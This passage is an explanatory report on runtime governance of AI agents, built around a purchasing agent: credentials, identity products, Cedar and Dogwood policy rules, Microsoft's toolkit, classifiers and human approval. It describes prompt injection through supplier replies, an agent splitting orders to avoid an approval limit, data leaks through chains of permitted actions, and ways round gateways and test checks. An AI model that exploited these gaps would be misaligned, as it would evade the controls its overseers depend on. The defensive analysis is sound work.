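Expiry is simple to handle for a five-minute task, but requests for quotes can take days, and the purchasing agent may have to read suppliers' replies after the employee it acts for has gone home. For such background work, Microsoft's flow provides refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away.

Suppose the agent emails three suppliers on Monday, receives the last quote on Thursday and drafts the order. The task is finished, but the refresh token still works. A week later, a hidden instruction in a late reply could make the agent use the employee's authority to write to a supplier for a purpose she never intended. Short-lived access tokens don't prevent this, because the agent can keep renewing them. The flow does offer some protection if the refresh token is stolen, because each renewal also requires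 proof of the agent's own identity.

Static passwords are riskier than temporary tokens. Okta's *Set up AI agent token exchange* covers stored secrets and service accounts as well as tokens. Okta keeps the secrets and account credentials in a vault and controls which agents may use them, but a copied password works until an administrator changes it.

The remedy is to tie the email credential to the request for monitors and cancel it when the order is complete. The harness may not detect that the order is complete if the agent stalls or a supplier never answers, so the credential also needs a latest end date. Microsoft offers access packages, which are sets of permissions that can expire on a set date. A person responsible for the agent receives a warning beforehand, and the access ends if they do nothing. This is a safe default, but the expiry date isn't tied to the task's completion. A 30-day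 package granted on that Monday would still have almost four weeks to run after the order.

Even a credential that expires on time may not show what the employee authorised. She asked for forty monitors, and the agent inferred that it should email suppliers. Montenegro sees this as the main weakness of authority for agents, because people approve goals and no record shows that they approved each action. Payment systems have a narrower solution. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction. A mandate for forty monitors at EUR 105 each would not cover forty at EUR 120. Signing every email in the same way would be impractical, because the employee might as well write the emails herself.

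*AI Identity* (2026) found that no existing standard covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that one proposal to combine existing standards for agents was still an individual draft in August 2026, without the backing of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force. For now, each supplier combines older standards in its own way.

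### Two identity products compared

Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta for AI Agents both give agents their own accounts. According to their documentation, they differ on who is responsible for the agent and where its credentials are stored.

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Okta for AI Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Every agent identity must have a sponsor on the business side; a technical owner is optional | Owners are optional; Okta recommends at least two |
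| Proof of identity | Agents rely on credentials held by a shared template, the blueprint | Each agent has one active method, such as a secret, a key pair or a client ID |
| Acting for a user | The agent combines the user's token with its own | The user must be signed in to an application linked to the agent |
| Longer-lasting access | Refresh tokens for background work | Stored secrets and service accounts |
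| Ending access | Access packages can expire; disabling a blueprint stops all its agents from signing in | Administrators can review access periodically and deactivate an agent |

Microsoft separates business responsibility from technical control. The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent, while the owner manages its settings and credentials. If a sponsor leaves, Entra passes the role to that person's manager, so the agent always has a named sponsor, although the manager may not know about the agent. Okta's overview also presents human ownership as part of registration, but the owner field on Okta's form is optional. A customer that wants an owner for every agent has to require one itself.

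Microsoft's blueprint makes large numbers of agents easier to manage. According to Microsoft, permissions granted to a blueprint can pass to all its agents, and an administrator can stop them all by disabling the blueprint. But Compass Security's outside test, *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), found that credentials could be added only to the blueprint, so a stolen credential may expose every agent under it. When a company adopts another firm's blueprint, that firm keeps the credential, and the company depends on how well the firm protects it.

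Compass Security also tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft's safeguards blocked 97 and allowed 944, six of which the testers classed as dangerous. Most of the 944 may be reasonable for an agent to have, so the ratio doesn't measure how secure the product is. But some of the allowed permissions had effects similar to those of blocked ones, so an administrator can't rely on the block list to keep an agent's access within safe limits.

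With Okta, agents don't share a template's credential in this way, but its authentication methods differ in strength. Okta recommends a client ID alone for programs that can't store a secret, such as coding agents on a person's own machine. A client ID is public, so it does little to prove which program is calling. Coding agents are also among the agents that can do the most, because they often run commands directly. Compass Security tested only Microsoft's product, so its results don't show whether Microsoft's or Okta's is safer.

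An agent with its own identity can still be hard to spot in the records. Microsoft lists as a limitation that its audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. Some agents also have a user account, and anything they do through it is logged as a user's activity. An investigator has to look up the account's identifier to learn that it belongs to an agent.

### Grading, testing and signing off

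An identity product can show which agent is calling, but someone still has to decide whether the organisation should run that agent. AI governance platforms support this decision by keeping a record of each use of AI, its risks and the evidence for approving it. Frontier lists IBM, Credo AI and ModelOp among 46 suppliers in or near this market. Its assessment relies on public documents, and it warns that a product may list AI systems across a whole company but control only some of them.

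IBM's watsonx.governance combines oversight of AI with the tools that companies already use for risk and compliance, according to Ashoori and Byrd (2026) in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*. IBM also plans agents that help automate the risk and compliance work when a customer registers a new use of AI. The announcement, which is IBM's own marketing, doesn't explain how the product arrives at a risk grade. Singulr AI, a smaller supplier, is more specific about its Agent Pulse product. It grades an agent by its model access, its connected tools and servers, and its response to simulated attacks, according to the supplier's account in Help Net Security's *Singulr AI's Agent Pulse delivers enforceable runtime governance and visibility*.

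An agent's grade should depend more on what it can do than on which model it uses, because the same model can be used for both low-risk and high-risk work. If the purchasing agent could only read catalogues and compare prices, a mistake would waste some of an employee's time, and her manager could reasonably approve the agent. Because it can draft orders up to EUR 5,000, purchasing and security staff should review it. If it could also pay invoices, a mistake might be impossible to reverse, and a senior manager should have to accept that risk.

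Testing should cover the agent as the company will run it, including its harness and tools. For the purchasing agent, testers could set up a copy of the purchasing system, plant misleading text in some of the quotes and check which orders end up in the database. If 300 independent trials produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 2,000 orders a year, that rate would mean about 20 violations. These figures assume that real orders resemble the test orders.

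Approval may involve less scrutiny than the word suggests. Administrators of the AWS registry can set it to approve every new record automatically, though this setting is off by default. Approval in the registry also determines only whether people can find a record. *Agent Discovery at Runtime with AWS Agent Registry*, by Caylent, a consultancy that partnered with AWS on the launch, explains that agents keep running in their existing environments while the registry manages their records. If a curator rejects the purchasing agent, it is hidden from the catalogue but can still place orders.

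### How an approval goes stale

A properly reviewed approval shows that a named person, on a certain date, accepted the evidence about one configuration of an agent for a stated purpose. The company relies on that decision every time the agent runs, even if much has changed since. A new version of the model may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored. An edit to the standing instructions may remove the sentence about comparing three quotes. If a developer also lets the order-drafting tool submit orders, the agent can commit the company's money, although its name, owner and credential have not changed.

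A registry could catch some of these changes by requiring a new approval whenever somebody edits a record. But it wouldn't require one if a developer changed the agent's prompt without editing the record. Singulr says its product tracks changes to an agent's configuration while the agent is in use, which would address this problem if it works as described.

The component list allows a more direct check, in which the harness compares the current prompts, tool descriptions and software versions with the approved ones before each run and stops if they differ. If every difference needs the same approval, however, developers who must wait two weeks to correct a spelling mistake will look for a way around the process. An organisation could instead repeat the automated tests after any change to the text and require a new sign-off when the agent gains a tool, a data source or a higher spending limit.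 A new model should prompt the full set of tests, because nobody can tell from its name how its behaviour has changed.

Few of these checks run when an agent calls a tool, even in systems designed around them. Oswal and Cadeddu include supply chain among their five functions, but their product, which is in a few private pilots, doesn't check an agent's components when it authorises an action. If someone had replaced one of those components the day before, the system would still authenticate the agent, apply the same rules and accurately record what it did.

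## Rules that decide whether an action may run

Once an organisation knows which agent is calling and for whom, a policy engine can decide whether the call may run. The decision is a function of four inputs:

decision = *P*(who, action, target, context)

When the purchasing agent orders forty monitors, "who" is the agent acting for a named employee. The action is drafting an order, and the target is the supplier's record in the purchasing system. The context includes the price, the date and any approval on file. The function can return four results:

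- Allow: the call runs as proposed.
- Deny: the call doesn't run, and the agent usually receives an error message.
- Modify: the call runs in an altered form, for example without an employee's home address.
- Ask a person: the call waits until someone approves or rejects it.

Many engines offer only some of these. Cedar, Amazon's rule language, for example, returns allow or deny. Modifying a call works better for removing data than for changing numbers. A rule that cut the order to thirty monitors to fit a spending limit would create an order nobody requested.

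### When no rule applies or the engine fails

An organisation also has to decide what happens to a call that no rule covers. The engine refuses the call under default-deny and lets it run under default-allow. A separate setting applies when the engine crashes, takes too long or can't fetch a fact it needs. A system that fails closed then blocks the call, and one that fails open lets it through.

Suppose a developer gives the purchasing agent a tool for paying invoices, and nobody writes a rule about it. Under default-allow, the agent can pay invoices immediately. Failing closed doesn't prevent this, because the engine hasn't failed. Under default-deny, the agent can't use the tool until someone writes a rule that permits it.

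A fail-closed engine also causes problems when it goes down, because agents can't make purchases or cancel duplicate payments. An organisation could reasonably block orders during an outage but still allow catalogue searches.

### Amazon's rules at the gateway

*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is Amazon's product for applying such rules at a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March, in thirteen of the company's cloud regions. An order for monitors would pass through it as follows:

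1. An administrator connects the purchasing system's tools to a gateway and attaches a policy engine. The service builds a schema from the tool list, so that rules can refer only to real tools and arguments.
2. The administrator writes rules, and the service checks them against the schema.
3. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny.
4. The agent sends its order, along with a signed token that identifies the user.
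5. The engine compares the call with the rules, and the gateway forwards or rejects it.

If the order tool takes a supplier number and a total in whole euros, a Cedar rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Purchasing___draft_order",
  resource
)
when {
  ["S-104", "S-221", "S-387"].contains(context.input.supplier) &&
  context.input.total <= 5000
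};
```

The rule allows agents of signed-in users to order from three suppliers, up to EUR 5,000. Because the model supplies the total, the purchasing system still has to calculate it itself from the quantity and price.

Cedar allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. Security staff can therefore ban a supplier across the company with one "forbid" rule, without reading every permission other teams have written.

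Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls. These restrictions let AWS translate rules into mathematical formulas and search them for mistakes. The analysis can find a rule that requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier, and so never matches. It can also find a ban that cancels a permission, or show whether an edit makes the rules stricter or looser. In one of Amazon's examples, adding a condition to an exception makes a rule allow a discount on 73 limited-edition items that it used to block, even though the edit looks like a restriction.

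Such checks are useful because customers can describe rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. However, the analysis can't show whether a rule matches what the company meant. A rule with a limit of EUR 50,000 instead of EUR 5,000 would pass, because it is consistent and can match real orders.

Administrators can test a rule in log-only mode, in which the service records the rule's result without enforcing it. Rules can also use a classifier's results, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

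### Microsoft's rules inside the agent's program

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies its rules inside the agent's own program. The company's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages. One of them, a policy engine called Agent OS, determines whether an action may run. The others cover identity, limits on execution, reliability, compliance evidence, plug-ins and training.

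The engine attaches to hooks that existing agent frameworks (kits for building agents) already provide, such as callbacks in LangChain. It handles the same order in these steps:

1. A developer adds the toolkit to the agent's code and loads rules written in Cedar, in another policy language called Rego, or in YAML, a plain-text settings format.
2. The model proposes the order, and the harness prepares to run the tool.
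3. The framework's hook passes the tool's name and arguments to the engine.
4. The engine compares them with the rules and returns a decision.
5. The harness runs the tool or gives the agent a refusal.

Many of the rules depend on tool names. If a developer registers the order tool under a new name, rules written for the old name no longer match it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this among several gaps that Periculo, an outside security tester, found. Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies any tool that doesn't match a rule.

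### Where each system's coverage ends

| | AgentCore Policy | Agent Governance Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A gateway on the network path | A hook inside the agent's harness |
| Available facts | The user's signed identity, the tool and its arguments, and earlier calls if a rule refers to them | The tool and its arguments, plus any context that the developer passes in |
| Who installs it | Whoever routes the agents' tool traffic | The developer of each agent |
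| A call that no rule covers | The gateway denies it | The toolkit denies it in strict mode |
| Out of reach | Tools on the agent's own machine and calls that bypass the gateway | Agents built without the toolkit and programs that a permitted tool starts |

If the purchasing agent may run scripts on its own machine, starting one bypasses AgentCore Policy. The policy still applies if the script tries to place an order through the gateway. Microsoft's toolkit can block the script from starting, but once the script is running, its network connections don't pass through the toolkit's hook. Microsoft describes the toolkit as middleware and says it doesn't provide operating-system or hardware isolation.

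A company can use both, and each covers some calls the other misses. Neither covers a ready-made agent hosted by another supplier if that supplier offers no hook and sends the agent's tool calls over its own network. A toolkit with no rules loaded allows every action, even though the agent appears to be under control.

### How long a decision takes

Microsoft says the toolkit completes 99% of policy evaluations in under 0.1 milliseconds. This figure covers only the time taken to compare an action with the rules. Microsoft treats it as the full delay for a single agent running in one process.

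Messages between agents on different machines take longer because the toolkit also has to check who sent them. Microsoft's limitations page lists 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed message, including 1 to 3 milliseconds to verify a signature, less than 1 millisecond to look up a trust score and 1 to 10 milliseconds for the network. The first contact between two agents adds a handshake of 10 to 50 milliseconds.

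These parts add up to about 12 to 64 milliseconds for a first message and 2 to 14 for each later one, so Microsoft's range is only approximate. If agents exchanged 500 later messages one after another, the controls would add between one and seven seconds. That delay is tolerable for ordering monitors but might not be for software that has to respond instantly. Waiting for a person to approve an order would take far longer.

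### The claim to address all ten OWASP risks

Microsoft's launch post calls the toolkit the first to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks with deterministic enforcement in under a millisecond. It names a component for each risk. Microsoft's own documentation, in the versions published by May 2026, acknowledges limits that affect at least seven of them:

| Risk | Component | Acknowledged limit |
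|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A classifier that judges intent | No detection of planted instructions that corrupt the agent's reasoning |
| Tool misuse | Restrictions on tools and an MCP gateway | No detection of permitted actions that cause harm in combination |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Cryptographic identities and trust scores | No withdrawal of credentials that an agent still holds after a task |
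| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Signed plug-ins | Plug-ins may behave unsafely within their permitted scope |
| Unexpected code execution | Levels of privilege and resource limits | No isolation by the operating system or hardware |
| Memory and context poisoning | A majority vote among models | No check on where retrieved documents come from or how fresh they are |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Approval by a required number of people | Approvers may make unsafe decisions under time pressure |

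Several of these components could still reduce harm. For example, a ban on a tool holds even when the agent follows a planted instruction. But the classifier and the vote among models depend on judgement, so they can't offer the guarantee that "deterministic" suggests. The models may also agree on a mistake because they all read the same false document.

The documents mention no comparable gap for the other three risks (insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents), but this doesn't show that the components for them work. The claim that the toolkit addresses all ten risks is accurate if "address" means that it contains something relevant to each one. If it means that the toolkit prevents all ten, Microsoft's documentation contradicts it.

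### Turning the purchasing requirements into rules

Written requirements are rarely precise enough for an engine to apply. Koch proposes a method in five steps: extract the objective, rewrite it in a fixed form, judge whether software can enforce it while the agent runs, assign it to a type of control, and name the evidence and the responsible owner. The fixed form has seven parts:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

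For the rule about approved suppliers, they are:

- *a*, who acts: the purchasing agent;
- *x*, the type of action: creating a purchase order;
- *r*, what the action affects: the supplier's record;
- φ, the condition: the supplier is on the approved list;
- δ, the decision: allow or deny;
- ε, the evidence: a signed record of the decision;
- *o*, the owner: the purchasing department.

The last two parts require the company to decide in advance what record it will keep and who will be responsible for the rule. They don't affect whether the order runs.

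Koch considers a requirement suitable for a runtime rule if software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the condition leaves little to interpret, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would come too late. He rates the five requirements as follows:

| Requirement | How the company could implement it | Suitability for a runtime rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | Check the supplier's number against the list before creating an order | High |
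| Human approval above EUR 5,000 | Hold the order until a named person has approved it | High |
| Access only to necessary systems | Issue limited credentials and deny other tools | High to medium |
| Fair, explainable and contestable ranking | Design the ranking with care, audit it periodically and have people review exceptions | Low |
| Traceable and replayable actions | Record each call, result and decision, and keep the records | Medium to high |

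Even the spending threshold needs interpretation. Forty monitors at EUR 120 each cost EUR 4,800 before tax, but EUR 5,808 with 21% value-added tax. Someone has to decide which figure counts before anyone can write the rule.

Fair ranking is much harder to express as a rule. The acting party is the agent and the action is ranking suppliers, but the condition would have to be "the ranking is fair", which no engine can evaluate. The company could substitute a precise condition that an engine can enforce, but it would not mean the same as "fair". Requiring the lowest price would reject a supplier who charged EUR 2 more per monitor but offered a much longer warranty. Capping each supplier's share at 40% of orders might force the company to buy from a worse supplier. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb.

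Unfairness may also be invisible in any single order. If one supplier won 80% of a year's orders but made the best offer in only 30% of cases, an auditor would have good reason to investigate. A check on a single order can't reveal this pattern, which supports Koch's choice of audits for this requirement.

Koch illustrates the method with this one hypothetical case and hasn't tested it on working agents. His ratings are reasoned judgements, and another reviewer might, for example, place the access requirement differently.

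### Two orders below the limit

Suppose the purchasing agent needs EUR 6,000 worth of monitors and drafts two orders for EUR 3,000 each. A rule that requires approval above EUR 5,000 allows both, because it is applied to each order separately. The agent may have split the purchase to avoid the limit or because the monitors were for two rooms.

A running total catches the second order. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the amounts of all orders in a chosen period, including the current one, the rule asks for approval when

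*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ > 5,000

The total is EUR 3,000 at the first order and EUR 6,000 at the second. Cedar can't calculate this total because it keeps no history. AWS has therefore published Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). AgentCore Policy supports Dogwood.

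A rule that caps total spending has to specify which events count toward the cap. InfoQ repeats an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, under a cap of $5,000. If the rule counts completed transfers, all three pass, because none has finished when the engine checks the others. If it counts requests, the engine refuses the third.

Counting requests has a drawback too, because it can overstate spending. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that the service records a request once it authorises the call, whether or not the tool then succeeds. If the purchasing system rejects a EUR 3,000 order because of a mistyped address, the EUR 3,000 still counts towards the total. The agent's corrected order would bring the total to EUR 6,000 and require approval, although the company has bought nothing.

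The total also covers only one session, a series of calls that share an identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* sets out several consequences:

- The calling application chooses the identifier, and a new one starts the total again from zero.
- A condition can look back no more than 24 hours, so it misses orders placed on Monday and Wednesday.
- When an administrator adds or changes a rule of this kind, the service ends the active sessions, and their replacements start with no history.

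The service also keeps a separate history for each caller on gateways that authenticate callers, according to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*. Two employees who each order EUR 3,000 of equipment for the same office therefore have separate totals. AWS recommends one session per conversation for most uses and a longer session per user for daily limits. It warns that its session-based limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, and the same applies to a running total.

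The purchasing system is a better place than the gateway to keep the total for a firm spending limit, because it holds every order, whichever agent or session produced it. The gateway's total can still stop an agent stuck in a loop.

The company has to decide which orders count toward the same total, wherever it keeps that total. If it adds up everything a department buys, EUR 3,000 of monitors and EUR 3,000 of printer paper will trigger an approval that the original rule didn't require. If it keeps a separate total for each supplier, the agent can avoid approval by splitting the monitors between two suppliers.

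### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Split orders are one example of how actions that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. Microsoft's limitations page gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could copy the customer list into a public channel without breaking either rule.

No engine that evaluates each call separately can reliably prevent this. Suppose the company wants to allow a Slack message unless the agent has already read the database. If the message itself doesn't reveal where its contents came from, the engine receives the same input in both cases and returns the same answer, so it either blocks harmless messages or allows the harmful one. A search for text patterns would miss a summary of the list in the agent's own words. Limiting the number of calls doesn't help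 much either, because two are enough to leak the list.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines are unsuited to agents for five reasons:

- They judge single requests and not plans.
- They treat a chain of delegation as one caller.
- They have no built-in way to give an agent a reduced share of another's authority.
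- They keep no history.
- They answer only yes or no.

Some newer products have begun to close these gaps. Dogwood records earlier events, and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification allows more than two answers. Judging a plan remains difficult, partly because an agent may change its plan after every result. Microsoft says it is working on having agents declare their intentions so the engine can check them in advance. A manipulated agent could declare a harmless plan, so the engine would also have to compare each later call with the declaration.

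Tallam's own design makes one decision using the whole delegation chain and the session's history, and controls on networks, identities, devices and data then enforce it. Besides allowing or denying an action, the system can pause it, refer it to a person, reduce the agent's authority, change the action, postpone it or undo it. Tallam's test program made decisions in a few millionths of a second and correctly narrowed delegated authority in every trial. But the trials covered only the core of the design, and Tallam leaves testing against a benchmark of live agents to future work. The results show that the program follows its own rules, but not how often it would stop harmful sequences of actions.

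### Conditions about earlier actions

The most direct remedy is a rule that depends on earlier actions, as the running total does. In an example from AWS, a healthcare agent may send outside notifications until it reads a patient's record. After that, the gateway refuses outside calls for the rest of the session. A similar rule would keep the agent from leaking the customer list in a Slack message, however it worded the message.

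But the rule also blocks messages unrelated to the patient, such as an order for printer paper. The company can reduce this problem by starting a new session for each task. The protection then depends on the agent not carrying information from one session to the next, for example in its stored memory.

Conditions about earlier actions can also be weaker than they appear. In another AWS example, a software agent must pass its tests before releasing a program, but the rule checks only that the agent ran the tests earlier in the session. An agent whose tests had failed could still release the program. To enforce the requirement, the rule would have to check the result the testing tool returned. A rule can similarly require two approvals, but AWS notes that counting the approvals doesn't establish that they came from two different people.

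According to InfoQ, these rules can also take longer to evaluate as the event history grows, and customers who use them lose the mathematical analysis that Cedar offers. The history has to be complete and in the right order, and it has to be protected because it may contain confidential data. AgentCore Policy limits customers to 25 such rules per engine. AWS's documentation gives the expected results for example sequences but includes no trial in which attackers tried to get around the rules.

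### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow tracking can protect a document without blocking all outside messages. The system labels data when the agent reads it, for example as public, internal or confidential, and gives each destination a clearance. Data may move only if the destination's clearance is at least as high as the data's label. If the agent combines several sources, the result takes the strictest of their labels.

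The purchasing agent shows why this is difficult to apply. Suppose it reads confidential quotes from suppliers A and B and then asks B whether it can deliver by Friday. The question is harmless, but the model wrote it after reading A's price. Outside software can't easily detect whether the price influenced the text, so strict tracking labels the whole message as containing A's confidential data and blocks it. As the agent reads more confidential data, it can send messages to fewer people.

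The company could make exceptions for fixed templates, or give a separate sub-agent access only to B's quote and have it correspond with B. Both options preserve the protection but require someone to redesign the work. Tallam also describes CaMeL, a system that determines the steps and data flow from the user's trusted request, to keep untrusted material from altering them. An agent built this way is less free to change course when a document contains something unexpected.

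Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* supports labels on data and clearances on tools, but the program running the agent has to track the labels and supply them for each decision. If the program fails to label a paragraph from a confidential contract as confidential, the engine will apply its rules as if the paragraph were not confidential. Microsoft describes the design but gives no test results.

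### Duties that follow a permitted action

Some requirements concern what must happen after an action. A company might let the purchasing agent draft an order on condition that it notifies the budget holder within a day. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that languages such as Cedar have no proper way to express this. Their system, AgenticRei, uses four kinds of statement from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission:

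- A permission says what an agent may do.
- A prohibition says what it may not do.
- An obligation says what it must do, often by a deadline.
- A dispensation releases it from an obligation.

AgenticRei reduces each tool call or message between agents to who is acting, what the action is and what it acts on. Its engine compares these facts with the rules and returns a permission or a refusal, along with any obligations. It also refuses the action if there is an error, a timeout or a missing rule.

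In one of the paper's examples, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment by itself. Approval from a named treasury authority overrides the ban, but the payment then creates a duty to file a report within 15 days. A dispensation removes that duty if the recipient is legally exempt. The policy states which rule takes priority.

In Cedar, a policy author could let a credential override a ban by writing the exception into the ban itself, forbidding the action unless the approval is present. Joshi and colleagues' claim that ordinary engines can't express such a policy is therefore too strong if it is about the resulting decisions. AgenticRei's advantage is that the priority is a separate rule, which a higher authority can control and an auditor can find. Cedar also has no equivalent of the duty to file a report.

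AgenticRei guarantees to record an obligation, but not that the agent will fulfil it. It adds the obligation to the tool's result as text, leaves the agent to act on it, and raises an alert if the deadline passes. For a simple notification, a company would do better to have the harness send the message automatically. Obligations also don't solve the Slack problem, because AgenticRei's stored rules contain no history of what each agent has done.

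In preliminary measurements on one computer, the prototype took under 10 milliseconds per decision. The researchers simulated credential verification and presented worked examples, but did not test the system against attacks on live agents. They also acknowledge that writing these policies requires expertise in governance and formal logic, which many companies lack.

### Two specifications with similar names

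A company that uses several agent frameworks may have to rewrite the same rule for each one. Two open projects try to prevent this.

People at Zenity, an agent security company, started the *Agent Control Standard*, which now belongs to the OWASP GenAI Security Project. OWASP describes it as defining how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can take effect through them, so it is mainly for the companies that build those platforms. OWASP names no adopters in its description.

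Microsoft's Agent Control Specification focuses on the rules and the format of each decision. A company writes a manifest, a file that lists which rules apply at which points in the agent's work. The eight points are when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down. At each point, the program running the agent sends the rule engine a description of the current situation and receives one of five answers: allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person, or transform. If the engine fails, the answer is deny.

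In Microsoft's example, a rule forbids an agent from emailing anyone outside the company. Programs written in Python and in Node, a system for running JavaScript, load the same manifest and refuse the same email. Microsoft also tests whether its software kits for different programming languages give the same answer when given the same description. Those tests don't show that two agent frameworks will describe a situation the same way. The specification keeps no history, so if one framework leaves the first EUR 3,000 order out of its description, its running total will be wrong, while frameworks that include the order will get it right.

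Microsoft has adopted the specification as the policy layer of version 5 of its own toolkit, but still labels it a public preview whose details may change. Eleven organisations endorse it on its page. IBM, KPMG and the network company Aviatrix describe experience with it, while most of the others express support or explain how their products fit. None of the eleven says how many agents in live use depend on it. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit Assess*, a consultancy's review of the wider toolkit, advises companies to wait for stable packages and the planned move to an independent foundation before committing to it in production.

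Both projects depend on agent platforms to provide the hooks. If a platform reports a tool call only after it has run, the company can record the call but not prevent it. If a platform has a hook before tool calls but none before model calls, the company can stop a forbidden order but can't keep a confidential document from reaching the model. If the purchasing agent were a hosted service with no hooks, the company would have no way to apply its manifest, even if the manifest were correct. It would have to rely on limiting the agent's credentials and checking orders in its own purchasing system.

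## Judgement at runtime: classifiers, supervising agents and human approval

Some limits depend on meaning, such as a ban on unauthorised promises in the purchasing agent's emails. Others depend on whether the agent is behaving unusually, or on the purpose of an action, since deleting old files may be what the user wanted or a harmful mistake. Organisations therefore supplement written rules with classifiers, statistical models of normal behaviour, other AI agents or people. All of these make mistakes, so a buyer needs to know how often they occur and what their consequences are.

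### What each judge receives and can do

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores text or a tool call for particular kinds of harm, such as violent content, leaked passwords or planted instructions. It usually receives little beyond the text, so it may detect a password in an email but lack the information to judge whether the recipient should have it. Other software then uses the score to block, edit or log the action.

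An anomaly detector compares an agent's behaviour with a record of what is normal for it, often using counts, times and destinations. Suppose the purchasing agent sends an average of 20 emails a day, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 60 emails is (60 − 20)/5 = 8 standard deviations above the average. The cause may be an attack or the end of the financial year, so it is usually sensible to slow the agent down and alert someone. The detector would miss the overpriced monitors, because a EUR 4,800 order to an approved supplier looks normal. It can also miss slow changes. *Why Business Alignment Is the Guardian Agent Category That Matters Most*, a commentary on a Gartner market guide, describes agents that drift from their purpose so gradually that only people who know the business process notice.

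"Guardian agent" is the research firm Gartner's term for an AI system that supervises other AI agents. It can follow a whole task and look things up, for instance by fetching the three quotes to check that the purchasing agent compared them. Depending on its permissions, it may also pause the agent or block a call. Holistic AI, which sells a guardian agent product, quotes Gartner's definition on its website. The definition covers a blend of governance and runtime controls, so a product sold as a guardian agent may consist partly of ordinary rules and logs.

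A human approver sees what the approval screen shows, typically the proposed tool call and the agent's explanation. The approver can also phone the supplier, or may know that the company has cancelled the office move. But people are slow, and they become less attentive over time.

### A classifier's score inside a written rule

In June 2026, AWS connected AgentCore Policy to Bedrock Guardrails, its service for checking content, so that a Cedar rule can depend on a classifier's score. To keep the purchasing agent from emailing passwords, a rule could look like this:

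```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Purchasing___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"GATEWAY-ID"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["PASSWORD"], [context.input.body])
    .maxConfidenceScore()
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, built several such rules and described how a call passes through them:

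1. The gateway intercepts the call and starts the policy evaluation.
2. The policy service sends the field named in the rule, here the email's body, to Bedrock Guardrails.
3. Bedrock Guardrails returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. The engine denies the call if the score exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the other rules decide.
5. A separate type of rule can check the result after the action has run and withhold it from the caller.

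Withholding a tool's result can keep confidential data from spreading, but it doesn't undo an order the tool has already placed. Checking results also lets rules examine more than a tool's inputs, which are all that ordinary AgentCore rules can use, according to AWS's *Policy schema constraints*.

The term "confidence score" is misleading for some of the checks. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, a repost of an AWS article, explains that scores for harmful content and prompt attacks measure severity, and only the score for sensitive information measures the model's certainty. Both kinds of score take one of six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1). AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* gives an example of tuning that lowers a threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. If the gateway receives those six values, this change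 has no effect, because both thresholds block only scores of 0.8 and 1.

Combining a rule with a classifier also makes the decision less predictable. Jinno sent the same violent Japanese sentence through a gateway four times, and it was blocked three times. The rule compares the classifier's score with an exact threshold, but the score can vary. When a badly constructed rule kept the service from evaluating one set of requests, the gateway refused them all, including harmless ones. A MuleSoft gateway that also uses Bedrock Guardrails lets customers allow traffic through if the check itself fails, or check only a percentage of traffic.

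Checking results also takes time. In one of Jinno's tests, the gateway had to collect the whole answer before checking it, so the text arrived all at once after about ten seconds instead of appearing piece by piece as it normally would.

AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests sending middle scores, where the case is uncertain, to human review. A Cedar rule can only allow or deny the call, so a developer who wants that review has to call the scoring service from the application's own code.

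### Why most alerts can be wrong

Three measures describe the mistakes of anything that sorts actions into harmful and harmless:

- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: TP/(TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that trigger an alert: TP/(TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that trigger an alert: FP/(FP + TN).

TP (true positives) is the number of harmful actions that triggered an alert, and FN (false negatives) is the number that did not. For harmless actions, FP (false positives) is the number that triggered an alert, and TN (true negatives) is the number that did not.

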